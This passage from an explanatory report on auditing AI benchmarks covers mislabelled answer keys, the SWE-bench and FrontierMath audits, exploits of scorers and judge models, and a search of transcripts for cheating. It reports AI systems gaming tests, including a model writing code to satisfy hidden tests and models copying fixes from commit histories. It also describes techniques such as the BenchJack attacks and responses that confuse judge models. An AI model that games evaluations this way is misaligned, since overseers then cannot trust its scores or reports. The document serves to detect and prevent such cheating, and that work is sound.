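A sound item has d near 1. On an item with the wrong key, strong systems choose the right answer and lose the point, so d is low. Land and Bikel fit each item's curve twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0. If the second curve fits the results better, stronger systems are less likely to match the key, and Land and Bikel list the item for review.

Land and Bikel tested 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Excluding items with no single right answer, 95% of the top 200 on the list were mislabelled. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, reached 91.5%. GPT-5.4 decided which keys were wrong by combining the judgements of several strong models, and people did not check all the items, so the 95% partly reflects agreement among strong models. Precision barely changed when Land and Bikel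 removed GPT-5.4 from the 114 models, but this cannot rule out mistakes that the other models share.

The share of suspicious items ranged from under 1% on a multiple-choice version of GSM8K to 32% on the hardest chat questions in RM-Bench, which tests whether models can pick the better of two responses. RM-Bench paired short "correct" responses with longer ones containing deliberate errors, and sometimes the short response had so little content that the flawed one was arguably better. Other errors came from answer keys that the designers had copied from older benchmarks without checking.

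### Few systems, related systems and several abilities

Item response theory was designed for exams with thousands of test takers, but benchmarks often have results from fewer than 100 models. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations. Land and Bikel measured how precision, the share of mislabelled items among their top 100 items, falls with fewer models. It was 98% with all 114 models, 97% with 57, 90% with 29, 85% with 15 and 71% with 7. With 7 models, counting disagreements did slightly better.

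*Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) applied a neural-network version of the theory to 12 models and 11 benchmarks. It concluded that current benchmarks are often saturated, contaminated and short of difficult items. That may be true of the benchmarks as a whole, but 12 models are too few to give much confidence in the estimates for individual items.

The systems' mix of abilities also affects how well the model can estimate the items. An evaluator comparing five leading systems can't fit the model to those five alone and has to add many weaker ones. But if the weaker systems all fail the hardest items, their results provide almost no information about the items that matter most for ranking the leaders.

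Estimates also depend on which models were tested. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that college mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics had the lowest average discrimination among MMLU subjects. This result is specific to those models and does not show that the questions are bad. The paper also warns that difficulty estimates become unstable when discrimination is near zero, because its formula for difficulty divides by discrimination.

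Models that share training data or a developer tend to make the same mistakes, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models. Land and Bikel left out near-duplicates but acknowledge that their 114 models still amount to fewer than 114 independent ones. However, when *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* removed one developer's models at a time from a pool of 122, the estimates for 1,000 MMLU-Pro items stayed relatively stable.

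The assumption of a single ability is harder to defend. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that in the one- and two-parameter models, a system with higher ability has a better predicted chance on every item, which doesn't fit a system that is excellent at law and poor at algebra. The paper's alternative represents systems and items as points in a shared space and adjusts the predicted chance of success by the distance between them. More complex models don't always help, though. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with several abilities than with one ability per benchmark. Using a single ability for all six benchmarks was also worse, which suggests that the benchmarks don't all measure the same thing.

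When a test measures several abilities, sound items can correlate negatively with each other, and a statistical check would wrongly flag them. The response matrix is therefore best used to decide which items people should examine first.

| Pattern of results | Possible explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Strong systems pass and weak ones fail | The item works | Keep it |
| Every system passes | The item is easy, or the scorer accepts wrong answers | Submit wrong answers on purpose |
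| Every system fails | The item is very hard, or the scorer rejects correct answers | Have an expert solve it and score the expert's answer |
| Weak systems do better than strong ones | The key is wrong, or strong systems fall for the same trap | Have an expert check the key |
| Success is unrelated to ability | The question is ambiguous, the scoring is erratic, or the item tests a separate skill | Read the systems' answers |

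### When a score exceeds the ceiling

Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 500 items mark correct answers wrong, so a system that answers every item correctly scores 94%. If the top five systems score between 93% and 94%, they have essentially solved the benchmark, even though they appear to have 6 or 7 points left to gain.

A score of 96% on the same benchmark would be a warning sign. The system would have passed 480 items, but only 470 are sound, so it must have passed at least 10 broken ones. If it also failed 8 sound items, it must have passed 18 broken ones. Passing a test that rejects correct answers usually requires information about what the test accepts, which suggests leaked answers or an exploit.

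There are two innocent explanations to rule out first. The auditors may have been wrong about some items, or the system may have guessed an unstated requirement. For example, a test might require a particular function name that the system chooses because it is the obvious one. One or two such successes out of 30 would not be surprising, but 18 would be.

A system can score below the ceiling and still pass broken items. For example, one that passes 440 sound items and 20 broken ones on a 500-item benchmark scores 92%, which looks plausible. Evaluators should therefore report the pass rate on broken items separately.

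Land and Bikel did something similar with reward models, which are trained to grade other models' responses. On the preference items their method flagged as mislabelled, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the answer key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. This suggests that the Skywork model had seen the benchmark's answers or its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the developers have not released its training data.

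### The SWE-bench Verified audit

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults remained. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

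OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function named get_annotation, which the task never mentions |
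| The tests check features that the task doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The task describes one bug in a mathematics function, but the tests cover three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

OpenAI's post states that the flawed tests "reject functionally correct submissions", which resolves a disagreement among secondary accounts about whether the tests reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones. The faults therefore lower honest scores. If all 82 tasks were impossible and the other 418 were sound, the ceiling would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. Progress seemed slow with almost 20 points left to gain, but scores may have been approaching a much lower ceiling.

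OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible because of their faults. These tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark. One test from the web framework Django required a parameter, edit_only, that the task did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The model chose to include it because hidden tests would check for it.

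To look for more contamination in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 rounds about each task. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks or their original fixes. Gemini supplied details of both the task description and the fix when given only a task's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

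### Why auditing only failures biases the estimate

The 59.4% figure is the error rate for the 138 audited tasks, not for all 500. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and impossible tests are much more common among those. The 82 tasks confirmed as faulty are 16.4% of the benchmark. The true rate could be higher, because OpenAI did not give the other 362 tasks the same review.

Auditing failures also finds mostly one kind of scoring error, correct answers marked wrong. Wrong answers marked correct are recorded as successes, so the audit doesn't check them.

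Suppose a system passes 400 items on a 500-item benchmark and fails 100. Twenty of the failures are correct answers marked wrong, and 20 of the passes are wrong answers marked correct, so 40 of the 500 items, or 8%, are broken. An evaluator who audits only the failures would find 20 broken items in 100 and, by applying that 20% rate to the whole benchmark, would estimate that 100 items are broken.

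The corrected score is also wrong, because an audit of failures can only raise scores. Giving the system credit for the 20 wrongly rejected answers raises its score from 80% to 84%, but it also has 20 successes that it didn't earn, so the right score is still 80%.

Reviewing a random sample of the passed items fixes this. Suppose the evaluator reviews all 100 failures and 80 of the 400 successes, and finds 20 broken items among the failures and 4 among the sampled successes. Each sampled success represents five successes, so the estimate is 20 + 4 × 5 = 40 broken items, with a standard error of about 9. The reviewers have to check how the system passed each sampled item, because a test that accepts wrong answers looks fine until someone submits one.

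### The SWE-bench Pro audit

SWE-bench Pro uses longer and more realistic programming tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation to use the benchmark.

An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks twice. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). The remaining 445 tasks received only the automated check, so both figures would be too low if the filter missed any broken tasks.

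Some of these faults let incomplete solutions pass, unlike those OpenAI reported in SWE-bench Verified. The engineers identified this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Such tasks don't lower the highest achievable score, so finding that 30% of tasks are broken does not imply a maximum score of 70%.

Removing these tasks leaves about 170 broken tasks by the agents' count and 180 by the engineers'. In most of them, the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest possible score would be between 75% and 77%. But the best system scored 80.3%, or 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 26 of the broken tasks.

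Some of the tasks reported as broken may only have been difficult, and a model could have guessed what the tests required. Models may also have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. To find out, evaluators would need to check how the top systems solved the broken tasks.

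An independent audit supports OpenAI's estimate, which is useful because OpenAI's own models compete on the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, includes a report from someone who checked the whole benchmark and found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests. The 170 to 180 tasks above are 23–25% of the benchmark, close to the top of that range.

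### The FrontierMath correction

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked for Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 in Tier 4, which is at research level.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch released a new version on June 12. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 135 problems were corrected and 12 removed, or 42% of the original 350. The review covered all the tiers and did not start from a list of failed problems, so 42% is a better estimate of FrontierMath's overall error rate than 59.4% is of SWE-bench Verified's. Backlist's *FrontierMath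 v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar.

The errors change how earlier results should be read. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined many runs of several models to count the problems that at least one run had solved. GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems in 32 runs, but only one of those had not been solved in any other run. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives the combined total as 57%. The later correction found that only 58% of the original problems had needed no repair, so some of this plateau, which had looked like a limit of the models, probably came from the benchmark. The 57% and 58% figures may be close by coincidence, since a problem with an error can still have a reachable answer. More runs could not have shown that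 the benchmark was partly responsible, because a model fails a problem with a wrong answer key however many times it tries.

An earlier repair was selective in a different way. In January 2026, Epoch corrected the wording of one Tier 4 problem and re-ran it only for models that had scored above 10% on that tier. This saved money, but weaker models had no chance to gain the point, so the correction could only widen the gap between them and the stronger ones.

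The June update corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, so 19 of the original 50 had errors. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect system would have scored 62% on the old version, and progress on Tier 4 would have appeared to stall. Epoch called the corrected tier saturated in September 2026, the same month it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had set a record on its index of mathematical ability.

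Tier 4 now has only 43 problems, which also limits how well it can separate the leading systems. By the coin-toss calculation, a system that solves all 43 in one run differs significantly from another only if the other fails at least six, so a perfect score can't be reliably distinguished from a score of 88% or more.

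## Testing whether a high score is possible without doing the task

An audit of failed items finds correct answers that the scorer rejects. To find wrong answers that it accepts, an evaluator submits work that does not do the task and looks for any credit. The hack rate of an exploit is

h = (items on which the exploit earns credit) / (all items)

If an exploit earns credit on 150 of 500 items, its hack rate is 30%. The easiest exploits to try take minutes and no skill, so it makes sense to try them first.

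### Random, constant and partial answers

Random guessing gives the baseline score for a multiple-choice test. With four options the expected score is 25%, but it rises to about 58% if the evaluator allows three attempts per item and counts the item as correct when any of them succeeds. If one option is correct more often than the others, always choosing it scores higher than guessing. For example, if B is correct for 160 of 500 items, a system that always answers B scores 32%.

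A partial-input baseline is a system that sees only part of each item. The idea comes from language tests, including a common type in which the system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Nobody can work that out from the second sentence alone, so a system that sees only that sentence should do no better than one that always picks the most common label. If it does better, the second sentences contain accidental clues. For example, writers may have used "not" more often in the contradictory sentences. Researchers call such clues annotation artifacts. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 argument by Bowman and Dahl that these artifacts made language benchmarks systematically overestimate models' abilities.

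Suppose a system sees only the four options on a 500-item test, without the questions, and scores 41%. Guessing would give 25% with a standard error of 1.9 points, so luck is not a plausible explanation. If the system knows the answer to a fraction f of the items and guesses the rest, then

f + 0.25(1 − f) = 0.41

and f is about 21%. The options alone give away roughly 107 items.

A high score from the answer options alone doesn't prove that systems that see the whole question rely on the same clues. Contamination could also explain the score, if the options were enough for the model to recall the answers. A simple classifier trained only on other items by the same writers can help distinguish clues from contamination, because it can learn the writers' habits but can't have memorized the test items.

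### One fixed answer against a model judge

Constant answers can also score well when the scorer is a language model. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested "null models", which return the same text whatever the question, on benchmarks including AlpacaEval 2.0. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a version of GPT-4 compares a system's responses to 805 instructions with those of a reference model.

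Responses containing self-praise or a request to be chosen won less than 1% of comparisons, so an evaluator who tried only these would have concluded that the benchmark could not be exploited. Zheng and colleagues then wrote a response that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, which confused the judge about what it was comparing. They improved this response by adding a string of characters found by automated search.

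| Benchmark | Fixed answer | Fixed answer plus search | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Keeping the questions private would not have stopped this attack, because Zheng and colleagues tuned the string on a separate public set of instructions, not the benchmarks' own. AlpacaEval 2.0 adjusts its win rates for length because model judges tend to favor long responses, but this safeguard raised the short fixed answer's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%. The judge was a 2023 model, so a newer one may well resist this string, but only a new attack on that judge would show whether it resists others.

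### Agents that do nothing

Agent benchmarks often score the state of the world at the end of a run, which can give agents another way to pass without doing the task. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), agents help simulated customers by using a company's database and following its policies, and the scorer compares the final database with the correct one. Some customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The database should then stay unchanged, which is also the result if the agent quits at once.

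*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, lower than the do-nothing agent. Another agent, which replied with the entire contents of the database, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. It passed more tasks than the do-nothing agent because some tasks also require a piece of text, and the scorer accepts that text anywhere in the reply.

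Requiring agents to succeed on every repeated run makes the problem worse, because a do-nothing agent then compares better with agents that try to do the tasks. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure reliability. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. GPT-4o solved fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on retail was below 25%. A do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time, so its airline score stays at 38% for any k.

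The same flaw appears outside customer service. WebArena, which tests whether agents can use websites, includes some tasks with no valid answer, and the model grading them accepted an empty reply. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing passed 4.4% of the tasks.

### Reporting the items that a do-nothing agent fails

A benchmark's overall score should come with a second score that covers only the tasks a do-nothing agent fails. Suppose a do-nothing agent passes 38 of 100 tasks, so the other 62 require action. Another agent that scores 35% overall may have passed anywhere from 0 to 35 of those 62, so its success rate on tasks that require action could be anything from 0% to 56%.

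The second score can also separate systems that appear tied. In this example, two agents might both score 60%:

| | Passed of the 38 that need no action | Passed of the 62 that need action | Overall | Score on the 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 36 | 24 | 60% | 39% |
| Agent B | 24 | 36 | 60% | 58% |

Agent A is cautious and often fails to complete the work. Agent B completes much more of it but also makes changes it should have refused to make. A buyer would want to be able to tell the two agents apart.

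Subtracting the do-nothing score from the total can understate an agent's success rate on the items that require action, because it assumes the agent passed every item that doesn't. An agent that passes 32 of the 38 no-action items and 38 of the 62 others scores 70%. Subtracting 38 from its 70 successes leaves 32 out of 62, or 52%, but the agent passed 61% of those 62 items.

The 38 items are still worth keeping because knowing when to refuse is part of the job, but success on them alone doesn't show that an agent understood the policy. Splitting the score makes each part less precise. At a success rate of 60%, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points on all 100 items and 6.2 on the remaining 62.

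### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned tests like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, about 40 checks drawn from a study of 17 widely used agent benchmarks and from earlier reports of faults. The checklist separates two requirements. Task validity means that a system can complete a task if and only if it has the skill the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the scorer gives credit if and only if the system completed the task.

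Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks. Seven failed on task validity, seven failed on outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. The checklist asks designers to publish the score of a trivial agent, but only the designers of GAIA, a test of general assistants, had done so. They reported the results of a search engine.

On SWE-Lancer, a test based on freelance programming jobs, agents could score 100% without doing any of the jobs by tampering with the hidden tests. Faults in other benchmarks affected only part of the score. KernelBench requires fast programs for graphics processors and checks them on random numbers, but some of the functions they must compute give the same result for almost any input. One takes the average of a softmax, an operation that converts n numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. That average is always 1/n, so a program could ignore its input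 and still be right. KernelBench also never varied the shape of the input data. Using additional tests, Zhu and colleagues estimated that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

The checklist was most useful on CVE-Bench, where there was a chance to repair the benchmark. In trial runs, agents passed one type of attack with suspicious consistency. They could reach the target server by a shortcut, and closing it cut success rates by 10 points. For another type of attack, the scorer checked for a trace of the attempt rather than evidence that it had worked, which inflated the results by 32.5 points.

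Trivial agents reveal only crude flaws, because a scorer that rejects blank submissions may still accept wrong ones. In one SWE-bench task about missing values in seaborn, a Python plotting library, the tests covered only rows in which both coordinates were missing, so a fix that could fail when just one was missing still passed. According to an earlier study that Zhu and colleagues cite, such undeserved passes are possible on about 5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. To find these cases, evaluators have to write plausible but wrong solutions.

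### How BenchJack attacks a benchmark

Besides submitting a blank or wrong answer, a capable agent can read files, run programs and change its environment. Wang and colleagues therefore built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark's scoring process. They used Anthropic's Claude Code as the agent in their experiments.

BenchJack first finds the programs that run and score the benchmark's items, then traces every point where the scorer receives something the tested agent controls, such as an answer, a file or printed output. It also lists every item so that it can later match each flaw to the items it affects.

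It then scans for eight classes of flaw. The coding agent has to mark each one as present, absent or uncertain and point to the relevant lines of code. Standard code-analysis programs help find suspicious patterns, but they miss many errors of logic.

| Flaw class | What goes wrong | Preventive check |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scorer share an environment, so the agent can interfere with the scoring | Run the scorer somewhere the agent cannot reach |
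| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can find the reference answers | Keep answers out of every file and site the agent can open |
| Code execution in the scorer | The scorer runs text from the agent as a program | Treat everything the agent submits as data |
| Manipulation of a model judge | The judge takes the agent's answer as instructions | Mark off the answer clearly and compare the verdict with fixed rules |
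| Weak string matching | A reply passes because it happens to contain the right words | Require a near-exact match for short answers |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | Some paths give credit without checking the work | Confirm that an empty submission scores zero on every item |
| Trusting untrusted output | The scorer believes results that the agent could have written | Produce the results independently |
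| Excessive permissions | The agent has network access or privileges that the task does not need | Grant only what the task requires |

The next step is to build an exploit. BenchJack has to run the benchmark the official way, with an ordinary agent harness, but it replaces the language model with a stand-in that returns prepared outputs. The exploit can't change the benchmark before the run starts or depend on a mistake by the evaluator, and it may use only information and actions available to a tested model.

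Finally, BenchJack runs the exploit, checks it against these rules and revises it to cover items it missed. The final record lists only the items on which the exploit earned credit. Running the exploit makes the results much more convincing than a list of suspected flaws. A coding agent may wrongly judge a line of code to be dangerous, but it is hard to dispute a perfect score from the official scorer when none of the work was done.

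### Ten benchmarks and 219 flaws

Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten agent benchmarks and found a working exploit for each. They describe the results on nine as near-perfect. The table also gives the hack rates after they patched each benchmark once and attacked it again.

| Benchmark | Skill tested | Items | Original hack rate | New hack rate after one patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | Long programming projects | 17 | 100% | 100% |
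| MLE-bench | Machine learning engineering | 75 | 99% | 99% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 241 | 100% | 95% |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 88 | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs | 500 | 100% | 80% |
| NetArena | Managing networks | 5,030 | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Longer programming tasks | 731 | 100% | 23% |
| AgentBench | Mixed tasks | 903 | 33% | 15% |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | 369 | 100% | 8% |
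| WebArena | Using websites | 812 | 100% | 6% |

AgentBench was the exception because it combines different kinds of task and the exploit worked on only one. The item count for Terminal-Bench comes from the detailed results, but the paper's overview lists 89 tasks.

Two of the original rates need qualifying. On WebArena, the stand-in also answered the calls to the model judge, which a tested model could not do, so the 100% is too high for items that depend on the judge. On MLE-bench, the exploit recovered the hidden answers from public data it downloaded. That seems to conflict with BenchJack's rule against downloading files to cheat, although a tested agent with internet access could do the same.

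These results are separate from an earlier set by the same team. In April, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported that the team's exploit agent had scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. The BenchJack paper, which followed in May, covers ten benchmarks, does not include GAIA and gives a rate of 100% for OSWorld.

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws across the ten benchmarks. This count is weaker evidence than the hack rates, because the scan records a flaw before any exploit has confirmed it. Most of the flaws affect either a single item or every item. Errors in scoring logic were common but tended to affect particular items. Isolation failures often exposed the whole benchmark, though they were less common.

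The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of how exploitable a benchmark is. On a 500-item test, 40 flaws that each affect a different item can add at most 8 percentage points to a score, while one flaw that affects every item can add 100. An attack on almost any item will reveal a flaw that affects all of them, but to find flaws in individual items, evaluators have to check every item. If 10 of the 500 items have flaws of their own, a random sample of 50 will miss all 10 about 35% of the time.

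### Patching and attacking again

To repair the benchmarks, Wang and colleagues gave a second coding agent the exploit and the list of flaws and told it to write a patch. They then reran the old exploit and had BenchJack look for a new one. Almost all the old exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones, and only four of the ten patches still cut the hack rate by more than half.

Wang and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a patch held was whether the scorer's evidence came from a separate process, user account or container that the agent could not tamper with. An agent with full control of the machine that runs the scorer can usually get around a patch to the code. For example, one patch to SkillsBench deleted suspicious files below a certain size, and the new attack used larger files.

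After patching, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both still relied on records of test runs that a submission could influence. But the patched Pro also restricted which files the submission could change, cut off the network and interpreted the test results outside the agent's container. Its hack rate fell to 23%, compared with 80% for Verified. Within Pro, the new attack worked on 171 of the 266 Python items (64%) and on none of the 465 items in other languages.

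FrontierSWE's 100% after patching is less certain than it looks because the attackers could not obtain the benchmark's real software environments. They used minimal substitutes, in which several scoring scripts stopped before the patch took effect. Wang and colleagues report that the attack also succeeded where the patch did run, because the agent and the scorer still shared a container.

The remaining weaknesses of OSWorld and WebArena were much simpler. On OSWorld, an agent could wait briefly and declare the task impossible, which earned credit on the 29 items where that was the correct response. On WebArena, one fixed reply listing many common short answers passed 52 items. Both strategies are only slightly more elaborate than the do-nothing agent and the agent that recites the database, so evaluators should rerun the simple baselines after every patch.

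Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle of patching and attacking on AgentBench, SWE-bench Pro, OSWorld and WebArena. After three rounds, the hack rate was below 10% on all four and zero on OSWorld and WebArena. This is encouraging, but they chose these four because the first patch had already worked well on them. AgentBench's hack rate started at 33%, so the paper's reported fall "from near 100%" applies only to the other three. Claude Code powered both the attacker and the defender, so they may have missed the same flaws.

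A patch can also make a benchmark reject correct solutions. The patched SWE-bench Verified rejects any submission that changes certain configuration files, even though a real bug fix might need to change them. The patched OSWorld gives zero on items whose expected result comes from the agent's own machine, which lowers the maximum score for every system. A low hack rate would not reveal either problem. Zhu and colleagues' checklist recommends an automatic solver that completes each task correctly. Evaluators can run it alongside the do-nothing agent after each change. The solver should pass every item, and the do-nothing agent should pass only those where inaction is the right response.

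### Does a high hack rate discredit existing scores?

The main objection to this kind of testing is that finding an exploit does not show that any tested system used it. BenchJack had the benchmark's source code and instructions to break it, while a system under test normally sees only its task. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show leading models using these exploits in normal runs, and that some exploits might be hard for a model to devise. They reply that models have repeatedly exploited other scorers without being told to, and the records of runs can be used to measure how often.

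That reply supports fixing benchmarks before using them, but it doesn't justify dismissing every score already published on them. The hack rate limits what a score can prove by itself. If s is a system's score and H is the share of items on which any exploit could earn credit, then honest successes make up at least

s − H

of the benchmark. A score of 70% with an H of 10% would guarantee that the system honestly solved at least 60% of the items. With an H of 100% there is no guarantee at all, although all 70% may be honest. Someone would have to examine the runs to find out.

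H has to count every item that at least one exploit works on. If one exploit works on 30 of 100 items and another on 25, with 10 in common, H is at least 45%. H also has to include exploits that nobody has discovered. A measured hack rate is therefore only a lower bound on H, and using it in the formula can make a score look more secure than it is.

### When an attack finds nothing

An attack can fail because the attacker lacked skill or budget, not only because the benchmark is sound. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues looked carefully for vulnerabilities in the implementation of SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench and OSWorld and recorded none. Less than a year later, BenchJack exploited all 500 items on SWE-bench Verified, 74 of 75 on MLE-bench and all 369 on OSWorld. The Berkeley team's hack rate on OSWorld rose from 73% to 100% between its April and May reports, most likely because the attack improved.

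If 20 independent attempts by the same attacker all fail, the chance that its next attempt succeeds is below about 14%, with 95% confidence. After 100 failures, it is below 3%. These limits don't apply to a stronger model, an attacker with more time or one that tries a different approach. Wang and colleagues note that BenchJack depends on the ability of the coding agent it directs, and that large benchmarks are expensive to attack.

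An evaluator who reports that a benchmark resisted attack should therefore state which model attacked it, what that model could see and change, how many attempts it made, and how much they cost. The evaluator should also give the result an expiry date, because a benchmark that withstood last year's coding agents has not been tested against this year's, and the systems being evaluated will have improved too.

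## Finding exploits in the records of runs

A hack rate measures how many items an exploit could pass. To find out whether a tested system actually used an exploit, an evaluator has to check its transcripts, and there are usually too many to read. In one study, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had nine models attempt 71 hacking tasks ten times each, which produced 6,390 transcripts, many of them longer than 10,000 words. Spot checks can easily miss a rare exploit. If five of 1,000 runs used one, someone who reads 50 transcripts at random will miss all five about 77% of the time.

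Evaluators therefore use language models to search for suspicious runs and have people check what the models find. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) combines the practices of several groups, including AISI and CAISI, into one procedure. The evaluator first defines the purpose of the analysis and organizes the transcripts. People then read a varied sample, because it is hard to specify what to look for before seeing how the systems behave.

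Simple counts help choose which transcripts to read. AISI noticed that about 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long. In those, 95% of the model's messages were refusals, so its failures on these tasks didn't show whether it could hack. Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading successful runs with suspiciously few steps, and runs in which a system solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. Both patterns can be signs of a shortcut.

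### Writing the rubric

A rubric is the written description of what a reviewer should flag. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes rubrics with a category for each known risk on a benchmark and a general "other" category. Each category has examples of what to include and what to exclude. A rubric for a bug-fixing benchmark might look like this:

| Category | Flag | Do not flag |
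|---|---|---|
| Looking up the fix | The agent downloads a later version of the project and reads the repaired code | The agent installs a package that the task needs |
| Fitting the tests | The agent adds a special case for the exact values in the tests | The agent runs the tests it was given and corrects a general fix |
| Removing a check | The agent deletes an assertion because it fails | The agent deletes an assertion that the task describes as wrong |
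| Other | The agent earns credit in some other way without repairing the bug | The agent repairs the bug by an unusual method |

The exclusions matter because exploits often resemble ordinary work. An agent that goes online may be copying an answer or reading a manual, and if the rubric's only instruction is "flag cheating", the reviewing model has to decide what counts as cheating.

The reviewing model also needs information that the transcript may not contain. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI reports that its reviewing models struggled to tell whether a run had succeeded, so it gave them the original score. They also wrongly flagged legitimate solutions to hacking puzzles until CAISI gave them the intended solutions.

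Unclear task instructions cause false alarms too. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench forbade agents from looking up more details about the security flaw, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the program's source code. The instructions also didn't say that agents had to use the specified flaw. CAISI clarified both points and found that clearer instructions of this kind reduced false alarms.

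### Flagging, checking and revising

CAISI gives each transcript to three reviewing models. Each model returns the categories that apply, a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI averages the confidence scores and reports a detection when the average is at least 5. The message numbers let a person go straight to the evidence. They also guard against a fault Dubois and colleagues describe, in which a reviewing model reports something that isn't in the transcript.

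The first version of the rubric should flag too much. CAISI began with crude criteria, such as flagging every internet search, then had people read the results and narrow the rules. A person can remove false alarms at this stage, but nobody will notice a kind of exploit that the reviewing models never flag. Runs on which the reviewers disagree also often show where a rule is unclear.

People also have to read a random sample of the unflagged runs. Otherwise, an evaluator can count the false alarms but can't estimate how many exploits the reviewing models missed. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding the reviewing model's decisions from the readers so that they aren't influenced by them. When people find an error, they revise the rubric, run the review again and keep their labels for later checks.

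Each revision makes the rubric fit the labelled runs a little better, including their peculiarities, so the final error rates should come from labelled runs that nobody used for revising. Dubois and colleagues refined a definition in their worked example, a search for refusals, after seeing the validation results, then checked the new version against the same validation set. Reusing the set is reasonable while developing a rubric, but it gives only weak evidence of the rubric's accuracy.

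The error rates need to be measured again whenever the reviewing model changes, because another model may interpret the same rubric differently. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), which checks whether models' answers follow from their reasoning, reports that the choice of reviewing model "proved consequential". The paper used one reviewing model for every system to keep all the results on the same scale. Two leaderboards that use different reviewing models may not be comparable, even if they share a rubric.

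### Attempts and successes

For each run, the reviewer should record separately whether the system tried an exploit and whether the exploit earned credit. CAISI's rubric has an extra flag, "unintended solution", for the second case. Its December 2025 study of old transcripts shows that the two can differ greatly.

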